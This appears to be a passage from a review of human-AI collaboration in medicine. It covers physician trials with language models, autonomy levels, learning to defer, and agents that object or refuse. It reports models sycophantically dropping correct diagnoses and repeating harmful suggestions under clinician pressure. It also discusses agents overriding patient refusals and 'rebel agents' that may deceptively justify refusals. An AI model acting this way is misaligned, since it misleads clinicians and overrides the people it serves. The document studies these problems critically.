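In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 50 physicians to reason through written diagnostic cases. Some could use GPT-4 and their usual reference sources, and the others only the usual sources. Access to GPT-4 made no clear difference to their scores, with an adjusted gain of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review. But GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have lacked practice in writing prompts.

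The same group then tested decisions about what to do next, which often have no single right answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked through five cases, and experts agreed in advance on how to score the answers. This time, physicians who used GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), but they spent about two minutes longer on each case.

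In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to make a version of GPT-4 work better with physicians by instructing it to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's and comment on where the two differed. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six cases in an hour. Some saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The others answered first with ordinary resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise them.

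A revised version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) adds a trial from April 2026 with a much newer model. Its cases come from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, with details changed for privacy. Each of 101 fully qualified physicians wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Specialists had already rated 4,249 possible actions for these cases, from harmful to necessary. A plan's precision is the share of its recommendations that were appropriate, and its recall is the share of the appropriate actions that it included, with more weight on actions that could prevent or cause serious harm. Its score is

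2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

so a plan with 90% precision and 60% recall scores 72%.

| | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh's diagnosis trial (50 physicians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh's management trial (92 physicians) | Lower | 6.5 points higher | Not clearly beaten by physicians with AI |
| Everett and colleagues (70 physicians) | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% or 90% |
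| Wu and colleagues (101 physicians) | Lower | Higher | Many systems higher still |

Physicians did better with AI than without it in three of the four trials, but the physician-AI pairs did not clearly beat the AI alone in any of them. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between the pairs and the AI alone, but they scored only 30 of the AI's own answers, so they could have missed a gap of several points. Their paper gives the AI's score as 90% in one place and 87% in another.

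The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the 75% for physicians without AI comes from the first answers of physicians who then consulted it. Some of their improvement may therefore come from looking at the case again. Wu and colleagues found a larger gap between physicians who used AI and those who didn't than between the assigned groups. But physicians chose whether to use it, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

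The AI also had an advantage in these comparisons because in each trial somebody had already examined the patient, asked the questions and written down the findings. The trials therefore did not test how well a doctor can draw out a frightened patient. The man with back pain who had just heard about his sibling's kidney cancer would have been an easier case for a model if the first paragraph of the write-up had included that fact.

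### When the facts have to come from the patient

In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues tested what happens when ordinary people consult a language model themselves. They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

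When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The models alone identified the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, compared with less than 44.2% for people using them.

People left out details that the model needed and didn't always use its correct suggestions. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and newer models have since surpassed them. A newer model may ask better questions, but a higher score on written cases wouldn't show that it does. An agent that helps patients directly needs to be tested with people who don't know which of their symptoms matter.

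### Results from real clinics

The strongest trials in real clinics test a narrower kind of help, in which software points out something on an image. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76), which suggests that the lighter workload did not cause radiologists to miss more cancers.

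In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients when software highlighted possible growths, compared with 40.4% without it. Most of the additional growths found with the software were small.

Even these results don't show whether accuracy gives patients what they want. Neither trial measured deaths from cancer, and the mammography trial did not measure overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. A woman who wants to know about every abnormality might value an extra finding much more than a woman who dreads unnecessary treatment would.

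There is less evidence on language models in working clinics. In 2025 OpenAI, which supplied the model, and Penda Health, a Kenyan company, reported on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Their tool checked the clinician's notes in the background and raised an alert when it detected a likely mistake. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The study did not find a clear difference in how many patients felt better. Still, the result is more relevant to practice than another set of written cases would be, because these clinicians were treating their own patients on ordinary working days.

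Long-term use of AI may also affect how well doctors perform without it. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine in their clinics. The study compared the periods before and after this change, so something else may have caused the drop. If AI use did cause it, a trial lasting one afternoon would not detect the effect.

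### When does advice help?

Advice can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Suppose a doctor working alone is right with probability *p*. After seeing the agent's advice, the doctor corrects a share *c* of the wrong answers and abandons a share *m* of the right ones. The doctor's accuracy then changes by

(1 − *p*) × *c* − *p* × *m*.

Suppose that, after seeing an agent's advice, a doctor corrects 40% of wrong answers and abandons 10% of right ones. The advice raises accuracy by 22.5 percentage points if the doctor starts out right 35% of the time, but lowers it by 5 points if the doctor starts out right 90% of the time. The break-even starting accuracy is *c* / (*c* + *m*), where *c* is the share of wrong answers corrected and *m* is the share of right answers abandoned. Here it is 80%. Experts are probably harder to mislead than this assumes, but they also have fewer mistakes to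 correct.

In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested PULSE, an agent that combines a language model with searches of the medical literature. Five junior specialists diagnosed 82 difficult cases of hormone disorders, then diagnosed them again after seeing the agent's suggestions. They corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their wrong diagnoses and overturned some correct ones, but all five became more accurate overall. Junior specialists averaged 34.6% accuracy without help, and these five reached between 47.6% and 56.1% with it. PULSE alone scored 57.3%, higher than any of the five.

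The study's one senior specialist, who was the most accurate doctor, scored 65.9% alone and did not take part in the assisted rounds. The study therefore tested collaboration only on the doctors who had the most to gain, and it does not show whether the agent would have helped or hindered the specialist.

Research outside medicine suggests that relative skill matters. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One explanation is that people who know a subject well can also tell when to trust advice about it.

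According to *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), two more recent meta-analyses show that clinicians assisted by language models do better on average than unassisted ones on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varies with the model, the study and the type of case, and journals may have been more likely to publish favourable results. A hospital therefore can't use this average to predict what will happen with its own doctors and software.

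### Bad advice accepted, good advice ignored

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. In a randomised study that Bokov and colleagues cite, clinicians became less accurate when an AI gave them systematically biased recommendations. Visual explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't remove the effect. Another study they cite found that explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although a fair number of the explanations contained errors.

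Training may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians who had studied how AI works and where it fails. A doctor can know that a system makes mistakes without knowing which of its answers are wrong. Better systems can make the problem harder, because a doctor who has seen 99 correct answers in a row has little reason to spend ten minutes checking the next.

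Doctors also ignore good advice. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, only 72 of the 101 physicians messaged the assistant, and they averaged 1.8 exchanges per case. Physicians left many appropriate recommendations from the chat out of their plans. If they had added everything the assistant recommended, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' own plans and the assistant's, because each had missed things the other included.

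That calculation probably overstates how much good advice doctors wasted. Many of the missing steps involved counselling or follow-up, and the program that graded the plans often counted a step as missing when the plan implied it without stating it. A doctor who writes "start antibiotics" may well intend to tell the patient when to come back. A long plan may also be less useful in a busy clinic than its score suggests, because somebody has to carry out every item.

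Some physicians may distrust the model because they can't judge how good it is. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 37 physicians to rate case analyses by models and by other doctors. The physicians saw models with higher benchmark scores as more capable, but noticed smaller differences between models as the scores rose. A doctor may therefore treat an excellent model much like a fairly good one, and either check both too little or trust both too little.

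### An agent that agrees too easily

The agent can also defer when it shouldn't. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 variants of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then received the case again with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis.

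When given an expert's reasoning, all 21 model variants included the correct diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. But the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve just by copying it. When given misleading reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21. GPT-4o fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting did not decline.

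The "clinician" in these tests was a piece of text, but something similar seems to happen with real clinicians. Lopez and colleagues also used material from the trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians had pasted in their own answers. Without the physician's list, 8.3% of GPT-4o's lists shared at least three diagnoses with it. When the model was given the physician's list, 79.4% did.

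This makes agreement a poor sign that the doctor is right. Suppose a doctor is 70% sure of a diagnosis. An independent agent would name it 80% of the time if it were correct and 10% of the time if it were not. If the agent names it, the doctor's confidence should rise to

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.95.

Now suppose the agent has read the doctor's opinion and agrees with the diagnosis 95% of the time when the doctor is right and 90% of the time when the doctor is wrong. Its agreement should raise the doctor's confidence only to 71%, though its reply could look the same on the screen as one from an agent that had not read the opinion.

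Lopez and colleagues also had a clinician argue with the models about their final diagnosis. Some models gave way to almost any argument. GPT-4o, for example, switched from a wrong diagnosis to the correct one every time the clinician argued for it, and from the correct diagnosis to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. The versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering switched much less often, accepting the correct diagnosis in 26% to 28% of cases and a wrong one in 6% to 7%. GPT-5 without extended reasoning accepted a wrong diagnosis more often when the clinician gave reasons for it (46%) than when the clinician simply asserted it (17%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it more often without reasons (74%) than with them (43%), a difference that a doctor can't be expected to guess from talking to the models.

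An agent should adapt its recommendation to a patient's stated values without changing its diagnosis to match her doctor's wrong guess. Lopez and colleagues tested only the doctor's influence. In Basu's small study, which used different models and a different scale, patients' values changed the recommendations only slightly. A model could conceivably defer too much on facts and too little on values, and developers would have to test for both to find out.

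### Who should answer first?

Whichever of the doctor and the AI agent gives an opinion first may anchor the other. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall score between the two orders (3 points in favour of AI first, with a confidence interval from about −2 to 8). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, but this was one of several secondary comparisons, so it needs confirming. When doctors went first, their scores on these items rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's opinion.

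Huang and colleagues compared similar arrangements, though with different doctors in each. Doctors who diagnosed first and then consulted PULSE ended up agreeing closely with it. Doctors who had its suggestions from the start agreed with it less but were about as accurate. The agent alone scored 57.3%, which falls within the range of scores for two of the three groups. Junior specialists in this arrangement scored between 45.1% and 59.8%, and residents, who are still in training, between 48.8% and 62.2%. At least one resident with the agent beat the agent alone, but by only about four of the 82 cases.

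It would be better if the doctor and the model each answered before seeing the other's opinion. Everett and colleagues intended something like this when they told the model to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but its input already included those answers, and they sometimes influenced its analysis. Software can enforce the separation by sending the model only the case and withholding its reply until the doctor has written down an answer. The doctor then has to do some work before getting help, which may be hard to accept in a ten-minute appointment.

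Lopez and colleagues tried remedies for cases where the model must be given the doctor's view. GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of runs when given the case alone, but in only 65.1% when misleading reasoning was attached. One remedy, adding a sentence that said the clinician was not confident in the reasoning, closed this gap without reducing the benefit of expert reasoning. A hospital could add the sentence automatically, which seems wise because the doctors who most need it are those who are confident but wrong.

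They also ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. The table shows how many of the clinician's harmful suggestions the models repeated, averaged over the 21 variants.

| Worst likely result of the suggestion | Repeated in at least one run | Repeated in more than half |
|---|---|---|
| Mild harm | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate harm | 54.6% | 23.0% |
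| Severe harm | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The improvement for a real user would be smaller than the table suggests, because a doctor normally asks once, and a harmful step that appears in one run out of 20 would rarely reach them even without the filter. The filter also removed about a fifth of the expert's helpful suggestions. Neither remedy reliably stopped the worst errors in every model. Depending on the prompt, GPT-5 repeated 37% to 52% of the potentially fatal suggestions at least once, compared with 41% without any of these prompts.

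Independence also helps when one model checks another. Wu and colleagues found that review by a different company's model improved the plan by 2.6 points more than self-review did, presumably because models from different companies make somewhat different mistakes.

### A limit on harm that the user sets

*Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the person and the agent each propose a short list of possible answers and revise it as they talk. The user sets a maximum rate for each of two kinds of failure by the agent. The agent causes counterfactual harm if it leaves out the correct answer when the person already had it, and it fails at complementarity if it leaves out the correct answer when the person had missed it.

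The program keeps a threshold for each kind of failure, and a higher threshold lets more answers onto the agent's list. Once the correct answer to a case is known, the program changes the threshold by

step size × (1 if the agent failed, otherwise 0, minus the maximum rate).

With a step size of 0.1 and a maximum failure rate of 5%, each failure raises the threshold by 0.095 and each success lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen successes therefore cancel one failure, which keeps failures near one in 20. Noorani and colleagues prove that after *T* cases the failure rate exceeds the maximum by no more than (1 + step size) / (step size × *T*). For a step size of 0.1, this bound is 11 percentage points after 100 cases and 1.1 after 1,000.

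The proof needs no assumptions about how people behave, which is unusual and valuable because people differ so much in how they treat advice. But the guarantee limits failures as a share of all cases, so if a doctor has the correct answer half the time, a 5% limit on counterfactual harm allows the agent to drop the correct answer in 10% of the cases where the doctor had it.

In one test, 50 people glimpsed a cluttered picture, guessed how many shapes of a certain kind it contained and revised the guess with the agent's help. With one setting, people who had the right number in their first guess abandoned it 35.3% of the time when the agent left it out, and 5.1% of the time otherwise. Difficult pictures may have misled both the person and the agent, which would exaggerate the gap. In a fairer comparison, people randomly assigned to an agent with a looser limit on this harm also abandoned more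 correct guesses. The medical test used a language model in place of the doctor.

The program needs the correct answer after every case to adjust its thresholds. That is possible for many diagnoses, though sometimes only after months. A preference-sensitive decision has no correct answer. A clinic might ask the patient later whether she was happy with her choice, but she would never know how the other treatment would have gone.

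### Does the choice fit the patient?

Researchers have measured goal concordance for decades in trials of patient decision aids, such as leaflets and videos. They usually establish what informed patients value, record what they choose and check whether the two match. A woman who most wants to avoid surgery but then has it would count as a mismatch.

The 2024 Cochrane review of patient decision aids covers 209 studies with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions. People who used an aid were 1.75 times as likely as those given usual care to make an informed choice that matched their values (21 studies, 95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.13). If 40 out of 100 patients would make such a choice with usual care, about 70 would with an aid. Knowledge scores rose by about 12 points out of 100. Appointments took no longer when patients used an aid beforehand, and about a minute and a half longer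 when they used it during the appointment.

A good leaflet already improves goal concordance, so an agent for patients should have to improve it more than a leaflet does, not just more than usual care.

There is much less evidence for decision aids that do use AI. In 2021 Prakash Jayakumar and colleagues reported a trial with 129 patients who had advanced knee arthritis and were considering a knee replacement. One group received an aid with information, questions about their preferences and a machine-learning forecast of each patient's likely outcome after surgery. The other group received educational material. The first group scored 20 percentage points higher on a test of decision quality. The trial can't show how much of this difference came from the forecast, because the educational material also lacked the questions about preferences, which ordinary decision aids include.

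None of the four physician trials described above could have measured goal concordance, because they used written cases instead of treating patients. Wu and colleagues publish a case that shows how a patient's wishes can complicate a decision. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of her cancer drug but wants to continue taking it. Gemini 2.5 Pro cites her wishes and proposes another infusion, given slowly and with precautions. GPT-5.5 proposes withholding the next dose and referring her to an allergy specialist, who might be able to make the drug tolerable for her in a hospital with intensive care. Wu and colleagues present GPT-5.5's plan as the stronger one.

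They may well be right, since that plan is safer and might still allow her to continue. But nobody knows how much risk she would accept for a chance of controlling the cancer, or whether she would want another infusion if the allergy specialist could not help. A score based on specialists' ratings of benefit and harm can't show which plan suits her. A doctor could find out by talking with her for ten minutes, but that conversation would not have counted toward the score in these trials.

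A trial that measured whether choices fit patients' goals would need real patients facing a decision that depends on their preferences. An interviewer with no other role in the trial could make sure each patient understands the options, then record her goals and limits. Some patients would then decide with their doctor, some with an agent, some with both, and some with their doctor and an ordinary decision aid. The researchers would check each choice against the patient's recorded goals and ask her again some months later, because her goals may have changed. They should report accuracy separately, so that a choice that fits her wishes but rests on a wrong diagnosis doesn't count as a success.

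## When should the agent act, defer, object or refuse?

Even an agent that improved patients' choices on average would make the wrong choice for some of them, so someone has to decide in advance which steps it may take by itself. Suppose a woman takes a daily tablet for high blood pressure and has two weeks' supply left. An agent could tell her so, recommend a renewal, order it unless she objects by Friday, or order it and tell her afterwards. It could also hold back, because her last few readings were low and her doctor may want to reduce the dose.

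### How much should the agent do alone?

Engineers have ranked the ways people and machines share decisions for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose five levels, each defined by the role left to the user.

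| Level | User's role | How an agent might handle the tablets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | It shows how many are left when she asks, and helps with the form she has opened. |
| 2 | Collaborator | It drafts the renewal while she takes her blood pressure, and she can take over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | It runs the renewal but asks about side effects and which pharmacy she prefers. |
| 4 | Approver | It prepares the order and asks her only to confirm it. |
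| 5 | Observer | It orders the tablets. She can read the log or switch the agent off. |

Ordering the tablets unless she objects by Friday has no clear place on this scale, because it counts silence as a yes. She has in effect approved the order if she reads the message and is content, but she has had no role if she is in hospital that week and never sees it.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, for example by requiring a very capable agent to ask before every step. In their view, the first level suits high-stakes work that takes expertise, and the fourth suits tasks with many small decisions where mistakes do little harm. They see few good uses for the fifth, but one is a task so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse. In the physician trials, doctors with AI never clearly beat the AI alone, but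 that result is not enough to put medicine in this category. The trials measured accuracy, and an agent that acts alone also gives the patient no chance to say what she wants.

The fourth level has a weakness that Feng and colleagues call rubber stamping. A user who has confirmed thirty harmless orders may confirm the next one without reading it, so more requests for approval can leave her with less control. An agent that asks her to confirm only unusual orders probably protects her better, if it can identify them.

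The scale also doesn't settle whose involvement counts. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, and in a hospital that is often the doctor. Suppose an agent changes the woman's dose once her doctor clicks "approve", and she finds out at the pharmacy. The agent is at level 4 for the doctor but at level 5 for the woman, who also lacks the off-switch that a level 5 user would have. A hospital that describes its agent by a single level should therefore say whose involvement that level describes.

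The decision also depends on whether anyone can undo the action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that designers decide whether a person must approve an action, but whether it is reversible depends on the action itself and on how hard it is to undo in practice. Software can cancel and rebook an appointment in a second, but the patient may lose her place and wait three more months. So an agent's permission to act alone should depend on how hard reversing the action would be for the patient.

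Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, and retest the agent when its developer adds a tool or moves it to a new setting. To find that level, testers would run the agent without help, then add user involvement until it reached a set success rate. This test would work poorly for decisions that depend on people's preferences. An agent that picked treatments without asking patients anything could still match an answer key, and would then be rated as ready to act alone.

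### Handing a case to someone better placed

Instead of fixing one level for every case, developers can train an agent to choose case by case whether to answer or to hand over to a person. Computer scientists call this learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, work out the best rule when every mistake counts the same. With a cost for the expert's time, the agent should hand over a case when

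agent's chance of error > expert's chance of error + cost of asking.

The agent has to measure the burden of asking an expert on the same scale as errors. Suppose that asking a radiologist is as bad as a 2-point increase in the chance of a mistake. On one scan, the agent has a 20% chance of error and the radiologist 25%, so the agent should answer, because 20 is less than 25 + 2. On another, the agent has a 10% chance of error and the radiologist 3%, so the agent should hand over, because 10 is more than 3 + 2. An older rule, which ignores the expert and hands over whatever the agent is least confident about, would wrongly hand over the first scan and keep the second.

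To teach the rule, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the answers the agent can give. During training, the agent gets credit for the correct answer and also for deferring on cases that the expert got right, so it can specialise. In their toy example, an expert classifies one group of cases perfectly, and the agent can use only a straight line to separate one kind of case from another. If the agent learns by itself, it tries to fit both groups with one line and fits neither. Learning alongside the expert lets it defer on the expert's group and separate the other group well.

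Their chest X-ray experts were simulated. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) used radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, made with and without AI assistance. They report that theirs is the first such test with real medical images and human readings.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
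| Radiologists who see the AI's output | 92.3% |
| Router that chooses between AI and radiologist | 92.0% |
| Router that can also choose a radiologist who sees the AI's output | 97.5% |

Ordinary learning to defer gained nothing over the AI alone, while the version with the extra choice gained more than 5 points and sent 38% of cases to a person. That improvement is large but needs repeating on more data. Different radiologists had read different images, so Sun and colleagues pooled their answers into one average reader, which doesn't behave like any actual radiologist. One version of the router also did just as well when it was given only the condition in question, without the X-ray. It seems to have learned which kind of reader suits which condition, which is useful but falls short of recognising a difficult case. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern on two larger sets of X-rays,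 though there they simulated both the AI and the radiologists' use of it.

Handing over a case can also change how well the expert does. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who knew that a model had declined to answer missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. Suppose an agent has a 12% chance of error, a doctor working alone has an 8% chance, and asking the doctor is as undesirable as 2 more percentage points of error. The agent should hand over the case, because 12 is more than 8 plus 2. But if knowing that the agent declined raises the doctor's chance of error to 11%, the total is 13 and the agent should answer. Developers therefore need to measure how well doctors do on cases the agent hands over, rather than rely on how well they do without an agent.

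*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a handover is most useful before the agent commits to an action, and may become less useful as the effects of its actions accumulate. If the agent hands a doubtful prescription to a pharmacist before the tablets leave the building, the pharmacist can fix it with a phone call. The paper also distinguishes deferring from asking for clarification, where the agent keeps control of the task and asks only for missing information. If the woman's blood pressure readings look odd because she has a new monitor, asking her one question may save the doctor from having to review the case.

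### Whose mistake is it?

The rule for deferring counts errors, so it needs a correct answer, and a preference-sensitive decision doesn't come with one.

Suppose 100 patients are in the same position as the one in the invented case. Watchful waiting best suits the sixty who share her weights, and intensive treatment best suits the forty who share the doctor's. An agent recommends intensive treatment to all 100. Suppose also that patients who get a clear explanation always choose what fits their own weights, and that explaining and asking subtracts 5 points.

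| What counts as correct | Agent's errors | Patients' errors | What the rule implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment specialists would choose, which is intensive for everyone | 0% | 60% | The agent never asks, because 0 is less than 65. |
| The treatment that fits each patient's weights | 60% | 0% | The agent always asks, because 60 is more than 5. |

The patients, forecasts and agent are the same in both rows. Whoever chose the answer key decided whose weights count, and the rule's results follow from that choice. A developer who trains an agent on past treatment decisions may make this choice without noticing, because hospital records show which treatments patients received but seldom which they would have preferred.

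Theories about when it is rational to leave a decision to an expert have a similar gap. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) notes that they assume the expert shares the values of the person who defers. The woman can sensibly accept a better forecaster's view of her illness and still choose her own treatment. She needs some reason to think the forecaster would weigh the outcomes as she does before she hands over that choice too.

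### A care robot and a refused medicine

If no formula can rank the goals, people can rank them beforehand and write the ranking into the agent's instructions. *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) describes how, using an imaginary robot that gives people their medicines at home. The robot reminds its user to take a medicine and he refuses. Leaving him alone would respect his autonomy, but giving him the medicine could prevent harm.

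Townsend and colleagues first draw the decision as a ladder. On the way up, the robot detects that a dose is due, registers the refusal and checks whether the medicine is critical. At the top, people make the moral choice by comparing the options and deciding which goal has priority in which circumstances. On the way down, the robot only carries out the steps that follow. Townsend and colleagues also ask the people making the choice to reason as if they did not know their own place in the situation, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls.

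The people then write each decision in the form "when A then B unless C". The "unless" part is called a defeater, and it lets them add exceptions without rewriting the rule. Finally, someone translates the rules into a language that the robot can run. The example has four rules:

| Medicine | Example | What the robot does after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Critical and urgent | Insulin | Gives it and calls for support at once |
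| Critical but less urgent | An antibiotic | Stands off for two hours, then gives it and calls for support |
| Not critical | A vitamin | Leaves it and counts the refusal |
| Not critical, refused ten times in a row | A vitamin | Calls for support and restarts the count |

The method's strength is that anyone can read the rules and object to them. The first rule deserves an objection because it has the robot give insulin to a man who has refused it, which the robot could do only by changing his mind or by using force or stealth. The law normally lets an adult refuse even life-saving treatment if he understands the consequences, yet none of the four rules has the robot check whether this man does. He may also have a reason to refuse that he hasn't told the robot. If he has skipped lunch and feels shaky, his blood sugar may already be low, and insulin could then kill him. A better rule would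 have the robot ask why he is refusing, measure his blood sugar if he agrees, and call a nurse, but not give the injection.

Translating a rule into code can also change it, so that a nurse who approved the written rule has not approved what the robot does. Under the second rule as written, the robot leaves the man alone for two hours. The code requires it to act *within* two hours, so it could return after five minutes. The written rule also covers moderate urgency, whereas the code allows the delay only when urgency is low.

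Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee people have thought of every exception. They also haven't yet gathered the views of the people who would set the priorities, so their example shows how to record a decision, not what patients or nurses would decide. They list patients among those to consult at one point but later name only professionals and carers. Patients' views seem the most important to gather for a robot that may override a refusal.

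### Objecting without taking over

*The AI Rebellion* (Aha and Coman, 2017) argues that it is often useful for an agent to say no to a person, despite what science fiction has taught people to expect. Aha and Coman call an agent that can object to a goal, or reject it, a rebel agent. One of their models for such an agent is an engineer who won't continue with a project until her supervisor delays the release to fix a dangerous flaw. They assume that the agent will explain its protest and try to negotiate whenever possible.

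Some machines can already refuse instructions. Aha and Coman describe handheld tools that refuse actions that violate the task's specification, in some cases by physically resisting the user's hand, and a robot that can turn down an instruction because it has no obligation to follow it, because another goal has priority, or because the action would be unsafe or wrong.

Their best argument is that when an agent rebels, it and the person usually have access to different facts or different views of what matters, and an objection reveals the difference. For example, people with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. If a doctor enters a daily dose, an agent that obeys is dangerous. It should point out the usual dose and decline to send the prescription until the doctor or a pharmacist has checked it again. Some cancer treatments do use daily doses, so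 the doctor may have a good reason, and the agent should then accept it.

Some of the reasons Aha and Coman list for an agent to object don't suit a clinic. They suggest that an agent might object to a task because it would learn nothing from it, but no patient should lose help for that reason. In *AI Rebel Agents* (2018), Coman and Aha also discuss agents that can produce a story to justify their rebellion, "either sincerely or deceptively". A deceptive objection would defeat the purpose of objecting, because it would mislead the doctor about why the agent had stopped. Aha and Coman also cite experiments in which a robot protested more intensely when a person repeated an order. Such protests could pressure a tired doctor or an anxious patient instead of usefully warning them.

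An agent's refusal is only an objection if the person has another way to act. If the doctor can still phone the pharmacy, the agent has only declined to take part in something it assesses as dangerous. If the hospital has closed every other route, the agent's refusal decides the matter, and whoever wrote its rules has more power over prescriptions than the doctor does. A hospital that lets an agent decline should therefore keep a second route open and make sure staff know how to use it.

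Declining to stop something also differs from declining to start it. Suppose a patient tells her agent to cancel an operation. The agent may ask whether she knows the next free date is in four months. If it then declines to cancel, it helps keep her in a treatment she has refused. She should be able to stop a treatment through the agent as easily as she agreed to it.

An agent also needs to object when a person presses for something worse. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) sets up a test in which a family caregiver urges a model to endorse an inferior treatment. In one version the caregiver presents it as the only manageable choice, and in another as a matter of beliefs about responsible care. The test is fair because the model receives pressure but no new facts. The caregiver never gives a specific obstacle, such as money or travel, and never claims a medical benefit. The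 model should ask what makes the better treatment unmanageable. If nobody can drive the patient to hospital on weekdays, the inferior treatment may be the best one available, or a volunteer driver may solve the problem.

### Machine paternalism and its opposite

The argument over how far agents should defer to patients began with McDougall's *Computer knows best?*, which warned that fixed, hidden values in a system such as Watson for Oncology could bring back paternalism. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* is more specific, noting that Watson ranked treatments by how much they lengthened life, without regard to quality of life.

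Ezio Di Nucci replied that McDougall had confused advice with decisions. He argued that a system reporting what the evidence supports leaves the doctor and patient as free to decide as before, and that with enough data, machine learning could make treatment more personal than ever. In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, McDougall (2019) answered that she had never predicted a catastrophe and saw opportunities for shared decision-making as well as risks.

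Di Nucci is right that people are free to ignore advice, but advice can also determine which options they discuss. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* explains that Watson sorted chemotherapy regimens into recommended, for consideration and not recommended. A hurried doctor may never mention a regimen from the last group, even if it was put there because it trades some survival for comfort. Data on similar patients can help personalize treatment by improving the forecast for a particular patient, but they support only a guess at how she weighs survival against comfort.

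An agent can also make the opposite mistake and accept whatever the patient says. Suppose a woman refuses a biopsy because her aunt died a month after having one, and she believes the needle spread the cancer. An agent that records her refusal and does nothing more has done what she said but left her mistaken belief uncorrected. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, one participant wanted an agent to leave emotion out, give its suggestion and let the person decide. Many patients may want the same, but a neutral suggestion wouldn't help this woman unless it addressed her belief about her aunt's death.

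*Ethics of AI in Medicine* distinguishes soft paternalism, which means acting in someone's interests against their stated preference when their capacity or information is reduced, from hard paternalism, which overrides a person who is competent and well informed. This distinction gives the agent a reason to check, before it accepts her refusal, whether she understands what the biopsy is for and what happens without it. If she doesn't, the agent should usually explain, and offer her a conversation with someone she trusts. Overriding her is much harder to justify, because she can still make up her own mind once she has the facts.

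Checking a patient's understanding also carries a risk, because the agent can easily conclude that anyone who disagrees is misinformed. One protection is to check the understanding of patients who accept the recommendation as carefully as that of patients who refuse it. If the agent questions only those who refuse, the check becomes a way to pressure them into accepting.

### What the law asks for

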